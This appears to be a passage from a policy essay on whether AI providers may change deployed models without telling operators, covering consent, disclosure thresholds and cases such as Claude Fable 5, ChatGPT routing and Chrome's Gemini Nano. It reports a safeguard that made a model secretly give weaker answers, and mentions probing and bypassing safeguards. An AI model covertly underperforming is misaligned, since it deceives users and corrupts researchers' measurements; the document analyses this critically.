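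Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the result came from a statistical mistake. Suppose half of a group rates policy A at 4 out of 5 and policy B at 2, while the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2 and looks less popular than either policy, although nobody rates it below both. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

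Meyer's group then compared the two explanations directly. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* that some people object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. The aversion seems to be real but far from universal.

In a 2019 talk with the same title as the original paper, Meyer went further and argued that health systems, businesses and other organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment. They impose policies on people anyway, and they won't know what those policies do without testing them. This is a good argument for A/B tests of AI models, since the alternative is often to give everyone an unproven version.

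But this argument depends on both versions already being acceptable. A provider may know that a new model is acceptable on average but not whether it is acceptable for a particular clinic's patients. The tests also need very little secrecy. People who know which version they are using may rate it differently, so a provider has a reason to withhold that during a test. It can still announce the test and tell operators afterwards which version they had.

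### Safeguards that people can probe

The argument for protective secrecy starts with how AI companies block misuse. A classifier, a separate AI system, flags requests that seem dangerous. The company can then openly refuse a flagged request, openly pass it to a weaker model, or weaken the answer without saying so.

A malicious user who is openly refused learns that the classifier flagged the request. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator thezvi calls this an "oracle", because every attempt reveals something about where the limits are. To compensate, the company has to flag a much wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard may therefore interfere with fewer honest users than a visible one.

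### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried this approach with Fable 5 in June 2026. The model had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners could use, but it had extra safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's answers), and the development of the most advanced language models.

Only the safeguard for frontier development was hidden. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported at launch that the model would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on high-risk queries. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to the older model.

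Some news reports confused these safeguards. The system card mentioned the hidden one and stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model in these cases. Fable 5 itself would answer, but less effectively. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly described the hidden safeguard as quiet, undocumented rerouting to a lesser model. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) wrongly described it as a defence against distillation.

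The hidden safeguard applied to requests such as help building pretraining pipelines, setting up infrastructure to train a model across many machines, or designing chips for machine learning. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original wording, in which Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

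These figures are small, but the effect on the organisations concerned may have been large. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all of the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that develop AI tend to be heavy users, but it could still have been large enough to distort their work.

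Anthropic explained in the system card that it introduced the restriction because it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban would not stop people who were willing to break it. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans achieve very little.

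Anthropic hid the safeguard for precision and also to save time, since a robust visible one takes time to build. Its other work on Fable 5 supports this. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards against cyberattacks.

Anthropic published the policy and hid only its use in particular cases. But the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* noted that the policy appeared on page 13 of the system card and that the launch post left it out.

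### The objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Writing in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose the visible restrictions, even if they were frustrating. But he objected to a model becoming less intelligent without notice, which he called "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology. The inconsistency made him suspect that the company's real aim was to protect its market position.

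Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "shockingly hostile". Goldman also quotes him as saying it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about research on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, although Anthropic had said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

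Howard's objection and some of Ball's are about who should be allowed to use the model for what, and an open refusal would not have resolved them. The other objections are about secrecy and matter more here. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that academic researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model. If a model secretly holds back, a researcher who measures how well it can help with AI development will get a score that is too low without knowing it.

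Secrecy also leads many users who aren't affected to suspect that they are. At 0.03%, about 3 requests in 10,000 would get a weakened answer. Suppose the model also gives a poor answer to 1% of requests for ordinary reasons. That makes 100 ordinary poor answers for every 3 deliberately weakened ones, so a user who suspects sabotage will nearly always be wrong but can't find out. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic's filters were already affecting the firm's work on running models efficiently. Other people insisted that the true rate had to be far above 0.03%, and nobody outside Anthropic could check either claim.

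For this reason thezvi argued that ten times as many visible downgrades would do less harm. A user who hits one at least knows it, and still gets an answer from a good model. But thezvi also pointed out, in Anthropic's favour, that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain kinds of output, and users usually can't see when that training has made an answer worse. If that is acceptable, hidden limits can't be wrong in every case. But such training normally applies to everyone, whereas Anthropic's safeguard singled out particular requests from users who believed they were getting the full model.

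### The reversal and what it cost

Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the release, and revised the system card on 11 June to describe a visible safeguard. In its apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development.

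The company also said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake. It didn't say how many more. The safeguards that were visible from the start give some idea of a broad classifier's drawbacks. On 10 June a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, though the question worked normally the next day. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered one. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

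These figures are not directly comparable to the 0.03%, because they cover different subjects and count sessions or test attempts instead of traffic. But they make it quite plausible that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, as Anthropic claims.

Visible safeguards can also be strong. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats them across the board. But on 12 June the US government issued an export-control order against the model after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved classifier, and Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes Anthropic's promise to notify users whenever it blocked a request. Even after learning of the gap, Anthropic kept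 the improved safeguard visible. It also relies on several layers of defence, so revealing more about any one of them is less risky.

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 lowered the model's capability, so the episode tests the argument for secrecy rather than the case for unannounced upgrades. That argument doesn't transfer easily to upgrades. Anthropic wanted to keep information from people who might misuse the model, and in doing so also kept it from honest users. With an upgrade, there is usually nobody the provider needs to hide it from. A provider might prefer not to advertise that its model has become better at hacking, but an operator responsible for preventing misuse would particularly need to know.

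### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

Secrecy can also be meant to protect users. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers noticed that it sometimes switched models without warning, most often during sensitive or emotional conversations. According to cdr.cz's *OpenAI čelí kritice*, a Czech news report, people who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-5 were switched to a more restricted model. They could not turn the switching off, and often could not tell when it happened. One complained that a hidden router turned the model menu into theatre. Others compared the switching to a television with the parental controls locked on in a home without children.

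Nick Turley of OpenAI replied that the switch was temporary and applied only to individual messages. OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT safer, especially for vulnerable people, by having a more cautious model answer people in a crisis. It had said earlier that it was working on better responses to signs of distress.

Users described the replacement as worse, but OpenAI chose it because the company expected it to handle these conversations better. By OpenAI's account, this was closer to an unannounced improvement than Fable 5's safeguard was, at least for these conversations. Not telling users may also be kinder, because telling someone that the system has classified them as distressed could upset them further or make them stop talking.

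That is a reason to choose the wording and timing of a notice carefully, but it doesn't require OpenAI to conceal which model is answering. A small label with the model's name beside each reply would reveal the switch without interrupting the conversation or commenting on the user's state of mind. It would not satisfy subscribers who wanted to turn the routing off, but they would at least know which model they were talking to.

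## The case for requiring the operator's informed consent

On the consent view, a provider must get the agreement of the operator responsible for a system before the system becomes materially more capable. A label showing which model is answering informs people of a change but gives them no say in it. The idea of informed consent comes from medicine and medical research, where people have argued for decades about what counts as agreement.

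### What informed consent requires

Doctors once expected patients simply to trust their decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this attitude gave way in the 20th century to one that puts patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

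A bioethics encyclopedia's entry, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists five commonly used elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. In surgery, for example, the surgeon has to explain the operation, and a patient capable of deciding has to understand the explanation and authorise the operation without pressure.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose account of consent has been very influential, describe it as "autonomous authorization". *“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART* reports that they consider an act autonomous only if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. The bioethics entry cites US polls in which most doctors took informed consent to mean either a signed form or a disclosure, but a patient can sign a form and receive a disclosure without giving consent in Faden and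 Beauchamp's sense.

*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* explains that consent lifts the default protection against interference with a person's body, property or life, but only for a particular action. A patient who agrees to a knee operation has not agreed to a hip operation, even if the surgeon sees that the hip needs one.

### The argument

Applied to AI upgrades, the argument runs as follows:

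1. An operator who agrees to use a system agrees to the system as the provider described it.
2. A material rise in capability makes that description false.
3. The operator's earlier agreement therefore does not cover the upgraded system.
4. A provider may not put a system to work under an operator's responsibility without the operator's agreement.
5. The provider therefore needs a new agreement before a material upgrade.

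Lines 3 and 5 are conclusions. The other three are premises, and people who think providers may upgrade freely can challenge each of them.

### What the operator agreed to

A provider can reply that the operator accepted upgrades by agreeing to terms of service that describe a service that will keep changing. A developer who calls OpenAI's chat-latest has little ground for complaint, because OpenAI openly says the model behind that name will change. But the reply fails for a developer who picked a snapshot to avoid such changes. Many operators are between these two cases, with a model name that looks fixed and terms they clicked through.

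It also matters whether people can consent to terms they haven't read. Medicine has the same problem. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), quoted by the University at Buffalo, points out that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts they have been told. If valid consent requires understanding, malpractice is widespread. But if no reform could make patients understand, requiring understanding would rule out valuable treatment and research.

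Bromwich and Millum (2013) avoid the dilemma by separating what the person asking for consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. On their account, consent can be valid even if the person giving it doesn't understand everything that ought to be disclosed. An operator who ignores a clear notice may then be bound by it, and a provider doesn't have to prove that anyone read it.

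A provider can claim informed consent only if it gave the operator the information. A clinic that accepts a clause allowing changes to the service still doesn't know that its assistant has become better at diagnosis. People often skip notices, but that doesn't excuse a provider for sending none.

People who accept the same terms may not all have consented to the same thing. In an older lawsuit over Chrome's collection of personal data, a US judge refused to let users sue as a class. Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can’t Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge agreed with Google that users varied too much in how far they had understood or consented. The plaintiffs then pressed individual claims. Google tried to have several of them dismissed and mostly failed, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*.

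### When an improvement makes a description false

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because many descriptions only set a minimum. If a company buys a transcription system sold as at least 95% accurate and an upgrade raises its accuracy to 98%, the description is still true. The upgrade makes the description false only if the operator was also relying on an upper limit.

Some operators rely on a system's limits. Suppose a school approves a homework assistant because it explains algebra well but can't write a passable essay. An upgrade that teaches it to write essays is an improvement by the provider's measures, but it removes the school's reason for approving the assistant. Providers rarely know about such reasons, because operators often discover a system's limits in their own tests and never report them. A provider therefore can't safely decide on its own that an improvement is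 harmless to everyone.

In medicine, patients may refuse even a treatment that would help them. The usual reason is that people should be free to choose what they think best in matters important to them. This principle conflicts with the defense of free upgrades that nobody is wronged by getting something better. Raicu (2025), in *From “Surprise and Delight” to “Startle and Dismay”*, makes a more practical point about consumer products. Companies used to say that they added unrequested features to "surprise and delight" customers, which assumes that the companies know what customers will like. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, surprised many users and, according to Google's help page, cannot be turned off.

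The appeal to personal freedom is weaker when the operator is an organisation. A hospital has no body or life of its own to protect, and upgrading its system without asking does it little wrong if it would gladly have agreed. If a hospital has a right to be asked, that right needs a different basis.

### Why an operator might have a right to be asked

Consent waives a protection that someone already has. If the operator has no protection against changes to the provider's own computers, it has nothing to waive, and the provider may upgrade its model without asking, just as a restaurant may change its oven without asking its customers.

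The most plausible reason to require the operator's consent is that the operator is responsible for how the system is used. A clinic has to answer for the advice its assistant gives, and it can't do this properly if somebody else decides what the assistant is able to do. But this responsibility may support only a right to be told about an upgrade, not a right to refuse it. Suppose a drug company starts filling the same vials with a stronger medicine. Doctors need to know, because they choose the dose, but that doesn't mean the company needs each doctor's permission to make the stronger version. It has to label it, and doctors can then decide whether to prescribe it.

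The comparison works because doctors can choose not to prescribe the new drug. An operator who is told that a model will change on Monday, and who can't keep the old one, can refuse only by leaving the service, which may mean shutting down a product. Advance notice gives an operator most of what consent would, but only if the operator can stay on the old version. The fourth premise is therefore strongest where operators can't easily switch, and fairly weak where a provider keeps old snapshots available.

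Device owners have a simpler claim. A provider that installs something on a person's own computer is using that person's property, so the ordinary protection against interference applies.

### Agreeing in advance to a service that changes

Asking for new consent before every material upgrade would be slow, so a provider might ask once, at the start, for agreement to future upgrades. The hardest question for the argument is whether this can count as informed consent, since the operator can't know what the later versions will do and the provider may not either.

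Medical research has long dealt with consent to things nobody can fully describe yet. People donate tissue for studies that scientists have not designed, or sign directives about research they might join after losing the ability to decide. *Advance research directives* discusses one solution, which is to stop tying the validity of consent to how much the person understands, and to treat consent as an act of communication between people that changes what one of them may do. On this account, an operator can consent to upgrades in advance, but the parties need to be clear about what they are permitting.

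Members of the public seem to accept broad consent but prefer specific consent. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* describes an experiment in which participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a woman had validly consented to give eggs to research. The average rating was 6.49 if she had received specific information, 5.79 with broad information and 4.87 with none. The experiment measured opinions about one sensitive kind of donation, so it doesn't settle what valid consent is. Egg donation is also a single act, whereas an operator is agreeing to a series of changes that may go on for years.

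Consent that is meant to last also becomes harder to interpret. *Consent as a compositional act* notes that researchers often can't tell whether they have valid consent to reuse archived personal data as their purposes change. It also finds that writers on consent hardly mention how people can withdraw it.

Advance consent to upgrades would need to be specific, foreseeable and revocable. A term that lets a provider modify the service at any time meets none of these conditions. A better term might let the provider replace the model's weights up to four times a year, with two weeks' notice each time, and require it to keep the old version running for three months. It might also require the provider to get the operator's consent again before giving the system web access or letting it send messages.

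This makes the consent specific, because it separates permitted changes from others. The operator can also foresee when changes will happen, but not their results, since nobody can promise in advance what a retrained model will be able to do. The parties could partly solve that by agreeing on tests and a margin. If the new version's score on any test moved by more than, say, five points in either direction, the advance consent would lapse and the provider would have to ask. US regulators use a related approach for medical software, in which a developer states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will control them.

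Letting operators withdraw consent is the most expensive condition to meet, because the provider has to keep old versions running. The two weeks of overlap that DeepSeek offered with V3.2-Exp may be too short for a hospital to test and approve a new model. Urgent security repairs, which protect other people as well as the operator, would have to be exempt.

### Update opacity

Even an operator who is told about an update and given a choice may not be able to understand what has changed. Hatherley calls this update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model can't say why its output for a given input differs from the previous version's. The more familiar problem is that nobody can say why a model gives a particular output at all. Explanation tools, such as maps that highlight the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, address that problem but describe only the current version.

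Hatherley illustrates two ways outputs can differ, a distinction he drew earlier with Sparrow. The first is change over time. A doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a second patient, who is identical in every relevant respect, and gets a completely different diagnosis.

The system can also differ between sites. Suppose the doctor travels to a second hospital that uses the same system and again sees a matching patient. The developer has updated each hospital's copy separately on local data, so the second copy gives a different diagnosis even though the doctor consulted both at the same time.

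Asking for consent again after each update wouldn't be enough if the system differs between sites. A hospital group that tests the system at one site and approves it for all of them would be approving the other copies based on a description of a different system. Each site would need its own tests, or at least a reason to believe that its copy behaves like the one the group tested.

A critic might see a double standard here, since human experts also change their minds, often without telling their colleagues, and clinical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain why their advice has changed, that small updates can change a model's behaviour more abruptly than new knowledge changes a person's, and that a model may affect millions of decisions at once. The first point needs some qualification for chatbots, which readily offer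 reasons if asked. But a chatbot usually has no access to its predecessor, so its explanation of why the two disagree may be a guess.

Update opacity supports the consent view by showing the harm of not telling operators about updates, but it also makes informed consent harder to obtain. If experts can't explain why a model's answers changed, an operator can't learn the reason from a notice. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) offers a more achievable standard, which is that a user understands enough about a change to identify it, communicate it and act on it appropriately. This doesn't require a full account of the model's workings. Patients similarly consent to drugs after learning the likely effects and risks, usually without learning the chemistry.

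Hatherley suggests that developers issue "update cards" after each update, listing new performance figures, changes in the training data and new limits. He doubts that these would help much with an individual case, because they describe the model in general. He would also like explanations of why two versions treated similar patients differently, but developers have done little work on such explanations, which would only approximate the real reasons. General information is more useful for deciding whether to accept an upgrade, because the operator makes that decision for a whole class of cases.

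### The clinician's consent and the patient's

When a clinician operates a system, the patient bears the result. The clinician, or more often the hospital, decides whether to use the system, while the patient decides what may happen to their own body. Since the patient's consent protects the patient, a hospital can't give it on their behalf by accepting an upgrade.

The hospital's interests may also differ from the patient's. A more capable system might let the hospital employ fewer specialists or see more patients in a day, while the patients bear the risk of new errors. So although the operator's consent is a check on the provider, it doesn't adequately protect the people the system affects.

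Still, asking each patient about every upgrade would be excessive. Patients don't expect to approve a doctor's new textbook, and most rely on the clinician's judgement about which tools to use. But two kinds of change seem to require asking the patient. The first is a change in the system's role, for example if software that used to flag suspicious scans begins to recommend treatment. The patient agreed to a doctor's decision, and the upgrade may have changed how much of that decision the doctor makes. The second is a change that turns care into research. Hatherley notes that continuous updating, in which a model keeps learning from new data, can blur the line between the two. If a provider tests versions on patients to see which works better, the stricter consent tradition that began with the Nuremberg Code becomes relevant.

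Individual clinicians are not well placed to give the operator's consent either. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a clinician may have access to documents about an update but no realistic chance to read them during acute care. Hospital rules may also keep clinicians from getting a second opinion. In practice, a committee or purchasing department would have to decide, then make sure clinicians know what it agreed to.

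### Gemini Nano in Chrome

The clearest recent dispute over consent to an added AI capability concerns Google's Chrome browser. On 4 May 2026 the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his site, That Privacy Guy. Chrome had been downloading a file called weights.bin, which contained Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's own computer. The model can detect scams, summarise pages and help people write. People who run Chrome on their own laptops are both its operators and its users, so it is easier to decide whose consent counts here than in a hospital.

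Hanff had set up a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit, in which a program visited websites without human input. According to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome created a folder for the model on 24 April and had the 4 GB file in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. While unpacking it, Chrome also installed a security update. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that the file was on its reporter's Mac and that Chrome never asked permission. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* rated the story "mostly true" because Chrome had not installed the file on mobile devices or on all computers.

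Hanff complained that users couldn't agree to the download beforehand or easily refuse it afterwards, because Chrome downloaded the file again if they deleted it. Google replied in a statement to 9to5Google (*Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*, 2026) that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model provided security features without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome would remove it if the computer ran low on resources. Google had also begun rolling out a setting in February that removed the model and stopped further downloads. 9to5Google's reporter found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

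People who have the setting can undo the installation more easily than Hanff's first account suggests. In the forum thread *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (2025), a developer asked how to stop the downloads, and Thomas Steiner replied that he knew of no way to turn off the scam detection that could trigger them. By August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026), Google's help page explained the setting and said that Chrome downloads the model only when the connection is unmetered and the device has about 20 GB of free space. The connection requirement partly answers the objection, raised by Malwarebytes among others, that the download could cost people on limited data plans real money.

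But letting users turn a feature off is not the same as asking them first. Hanff found that a single rollout controlled both the background download and the settings for on-device AI, so users might get the means to refuse only as the download began. Google's 2024 announcement doesn't make up for this, because Google aimed most of its announcements at developers, as SlashGear's *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* notes.

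Google's best defence is that the change was an improvement. Scam detection protects people who would never think to ask for it, and the browser figures from 2009 suggest that many would put off answering a prompt. Kiener (2021) argues in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* that a nudge undermines a patient's consent only if nobody could justify it to that patient. Google could probably justify default scam detection to most users, but it would be harder to justify a 4 GB download for writing help to someone who never uses it.

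The same model handles scam detection and writing help, so Google can't easily install the first and ask only about the second. Hanff proposes either a prompt with "allow" and "skip" buttons or a download that starts when someone first uses an AI feature. The delayed download would work well for writing help but not for scam detection, which has to be ready before the user encounters a scam. Google could at least have shown a visible notice when it installed the model and asked before switching on the writing features.

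Google also changed what it told users about the model. In a follow-up post, Hanff showed that the settings page used to say the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers", and that Google had removed those words. He suggested that the claim had been wrong, the design was changing, or Google's lawyers didn't want to defend the promise. The edit alone doesn't show that any data left users' computers, and Google repeated in a statement that week that the features worked without the cloud. But anyone who had left the setting on because of the promise was now relying on an assurance Google no longer gave.

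The legal claims are less settled than the facts. Hanff argues that Google broke the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. He says Google can't rely on that exception because Chrome works normally without the model (Quartz, 2026). Google emphasises the model's role in security, but it is unclear whether scam detection is part of the service people request when they use a browser. Hanff also alleges breaches of the EU's data protection law, which depend partly on whether Chrome processed personal data when it checked if a computer was powerful enough to run the model. Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome’s silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026) noted that no court had tested these claims.

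Most of the argument was about the first download, but later upgrades raise the consent question again. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome downloads new versions of Gemini Nano in the background and switches to them while the browser is running. Chrome also picks a larger or smaller model depending on the computer, so two people can get different models on the same website. A user can look up the installed version on an internal Chrome page, but a website that uses the model can't. The setting lets a user accept or refuse on-device AI as a whole, but not keep the version they have.

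## The case for disclosing material changes in a form outsiders can check

On the disclosure view, a provider may upgrade a system without asking the operator, but must announce material changes in a form that outsiders can check. When a drug company sells a stronger version of a medicine, a laboratory can test whether the label is accurate. Operators of hosted AI models receive notices of varying quality and rarely have a comparable way to check them.

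This view keeps much of what is attractive about the other two. Providers can still repair faults at once, and operators get the information they need to decide whether to keep using the system. Regulators, researchers and patients, who have no contract with the provider and would not be asked for consent, can also learn about the change. The difficulties are deciding which changes are material and checking whether the provider's account of them is true.

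### Why a provider's own account may not be enough

A company's summary of its changes can leave out important ones even if nobody means to mislead. Zhu measured this in *Silent Revision* (2026) for safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and checked whether a reader of the developer's own announcement or changelog would have learned of each change.

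Developers published such an account for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general type without saying what had changed or in which direction. Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. If a vague mention counts as a failure, the accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

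Zhu doesn't infer bad intent. The people who write a changelog may summarise a revision's main themes as they understood them and overlook individual commitments. The figures also depend on judgement. AI models assisted with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, Zhu made the final coding decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a mention was clear or vague.

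Model changelogs may be more or less complete than this, but their omissions would be harder to find, because people outside the company can't compare two versions of a hosted model line by line as they can two published documents.

Zhu proposes requiring an itemized list of what changed instead of a general explanation of why, a remedy that would suit models as well. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, it published a marked-up copy that showed all five material changes. The two accompanying prose summaries did not identify two of them. For a model, the equivalent of the marked-up copy would be a list of altered components and of scores before and after, whereas many release notes just mention "performance improvements".

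### Matching the assessment to the type of update

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* sorts updates into eight types and proposes assessing some much more thoroughly than others. A provider would carry out a comprehensive risk assessment when it expanded a model's capabilities (longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), added a feature (web search in Mistral's chatbot Le Chat) or brought the model to a new platform (the Gemini app for iPhones). Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simpler assessment or none. Policy would encourage safety improvements, which shouldn't face the same hurdles as an update that transforms what a model can do.

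The Future Society also recommends standard documentation for all model changes, including any that are exempt from assessment. It argues that this would help providers commercially, because businesses hesitate to build on a model that may change after they adopt it, and they remember the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers.

A provider can quickly sort updates by type before running any tests, but an update's type is a poor guide to its size. Launching an existing model on iPhones would require a full assessment even if the model didn't change. A retrained model with no new features might pass as a minor improvement. DeepSeek's October 2026 upgrade was such a model, and it raised one score by 11 points. The Future Society warns that large jumps in capability could escape review and calls for clear thresholds to prevent this, but it doesn't propose any figures.

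### Trustworthiness levels and disclosure thresholds

Ferrario and Hatherley developed a way to set such thresholds. They focus mainly on updates that stay within a system's approved limits, and so require no new approval, but still change how people should interpret its output.

When a system is first assessed, the provider draws up a trustworthiness profile. This is a list of things that matter for the system's correct functioning, such as accuracy, robustness, security and effective human oversight, each paired with a way to measure it. At any time *t*, the measurements form a list of numbers, **m**(*t*). A rule *L* then assigns each possible list to one of a few levels, so the system's trustworthiness level at time *t* is

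T(*t*) = L(**m**(*t*)).

In the simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and the boundaries between the three levels are at 0.68 and 0.90. A system that slips from 0.95 to 0.92 stays on the top level. If it falls to 0.89, it drops a level and the provider has to take stronger action, such as restoring the old version or having the system reassessed. With only a few broad levels, most small fluctuations have no consequences, although a system that hovers around 0.90 would still change levels repeatedly. European law has a related concept, "substantial modification", for changes that require a new assessment.

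The disclosure rule applies to changes within a level. After each update *i*, the provider calculates the distance Δ between the new measurements and those taken at deployment, *t*₀. It has to disclose the update if

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε,

where ε is a threshold chosen for that particular system. One simple measure of distance is the sum of the changes, ignoring whether each is up or down. Suppose an update moves accuracy by 1 percentage point, the share of patients recommended for transfer by 4, and the rate of false alarms by 2. The distance is 7. With a threshold of 5, the provider has to disclose the update even though accuracy hardly moved.

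This sum treats an improvement the same as a decline of equal size, so it would catch a covert upgrade. Ferrario and Hatherley mention that a provider could give declines more weight than improvements. That might suit a regulator worried about deterioration, but it would let larger upgrades go unannounced.

### An update to a stroke-triage system

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with an imaginary system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans, the time symptoms began, the patient's age and a stroke severity score to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. Doctors have little time to question a recommendation, so they rely on their experience of when the system is right.

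After eight months on the top level, new firmware for the network's CT scanners alters the images that the system receives. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, but scans from after the firmware change make up too much of the training data, so the model now weighs maps of blood flow in the brain differently. It recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. In borderline cases, the choice between treatment and transfer flips more often, and the pattern of overnight alerts changes. The system stays on the top level throughout, even though doctors can no longer predict its behavior as well from experience.

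Once the distance exceeds the threshold, a short notice appears on the triage screen with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. One tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction. The hospital's risk managers receive a longer summary, and auditors can consult a full record with the test results. The hospital confirms that it has received the information.

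That confirmation matters if something goes wrong. Suppose, four days after the update, a registrar who doesn't know about it keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that anyone told the registrar about the change. Under the proposed rule, there would be a record of either the notice or the provider's decision that the update was too small to need one, and the provider would have to answer for that decision.

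The rule works in this example only if the provider measures the right things. If the profile contained just overall accuracy and calibration (how well the model's stated probabilities match what happens), the distance would be close to zero and no notice would appear. The provider would already have to be tracking transfer recommendations by age group, which it might have had no reason to do before the update. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each case, as long as the reasons are documented. Outsiders could examine those reasons, but a hospital that cares about a group missing from the profile would still not be told of changes affecting that group. No one has yet tested whether notices of this kind help doctors in acute care, which Ferrario and Hatherley leave to future work.

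### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague term "material change" with three triggers. Each trigger creates its own duty, and a single update can set off more than one.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
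| Drift | Behaviour on a large set of prompts moves past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Drift covers changes that benchmarks may miss. To measure it, a provider could run a fixed set of prompts before and after an update, convert the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compare the results. The provider could also check how often the model produces output in the format a customer's software expects.

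The component trigger is the most useful of the three against covert upgrades because it requires no judgement about whether a change is material. If a provider raises the default reasoning effort, it has changed the computing budget and has to log the change, even if nobody has measured the effect. If the change also lifts benchmark scores past the threshold, the provider has to evaluate the system again. Most ways to make a system more capable without retraining it involve a listed component.

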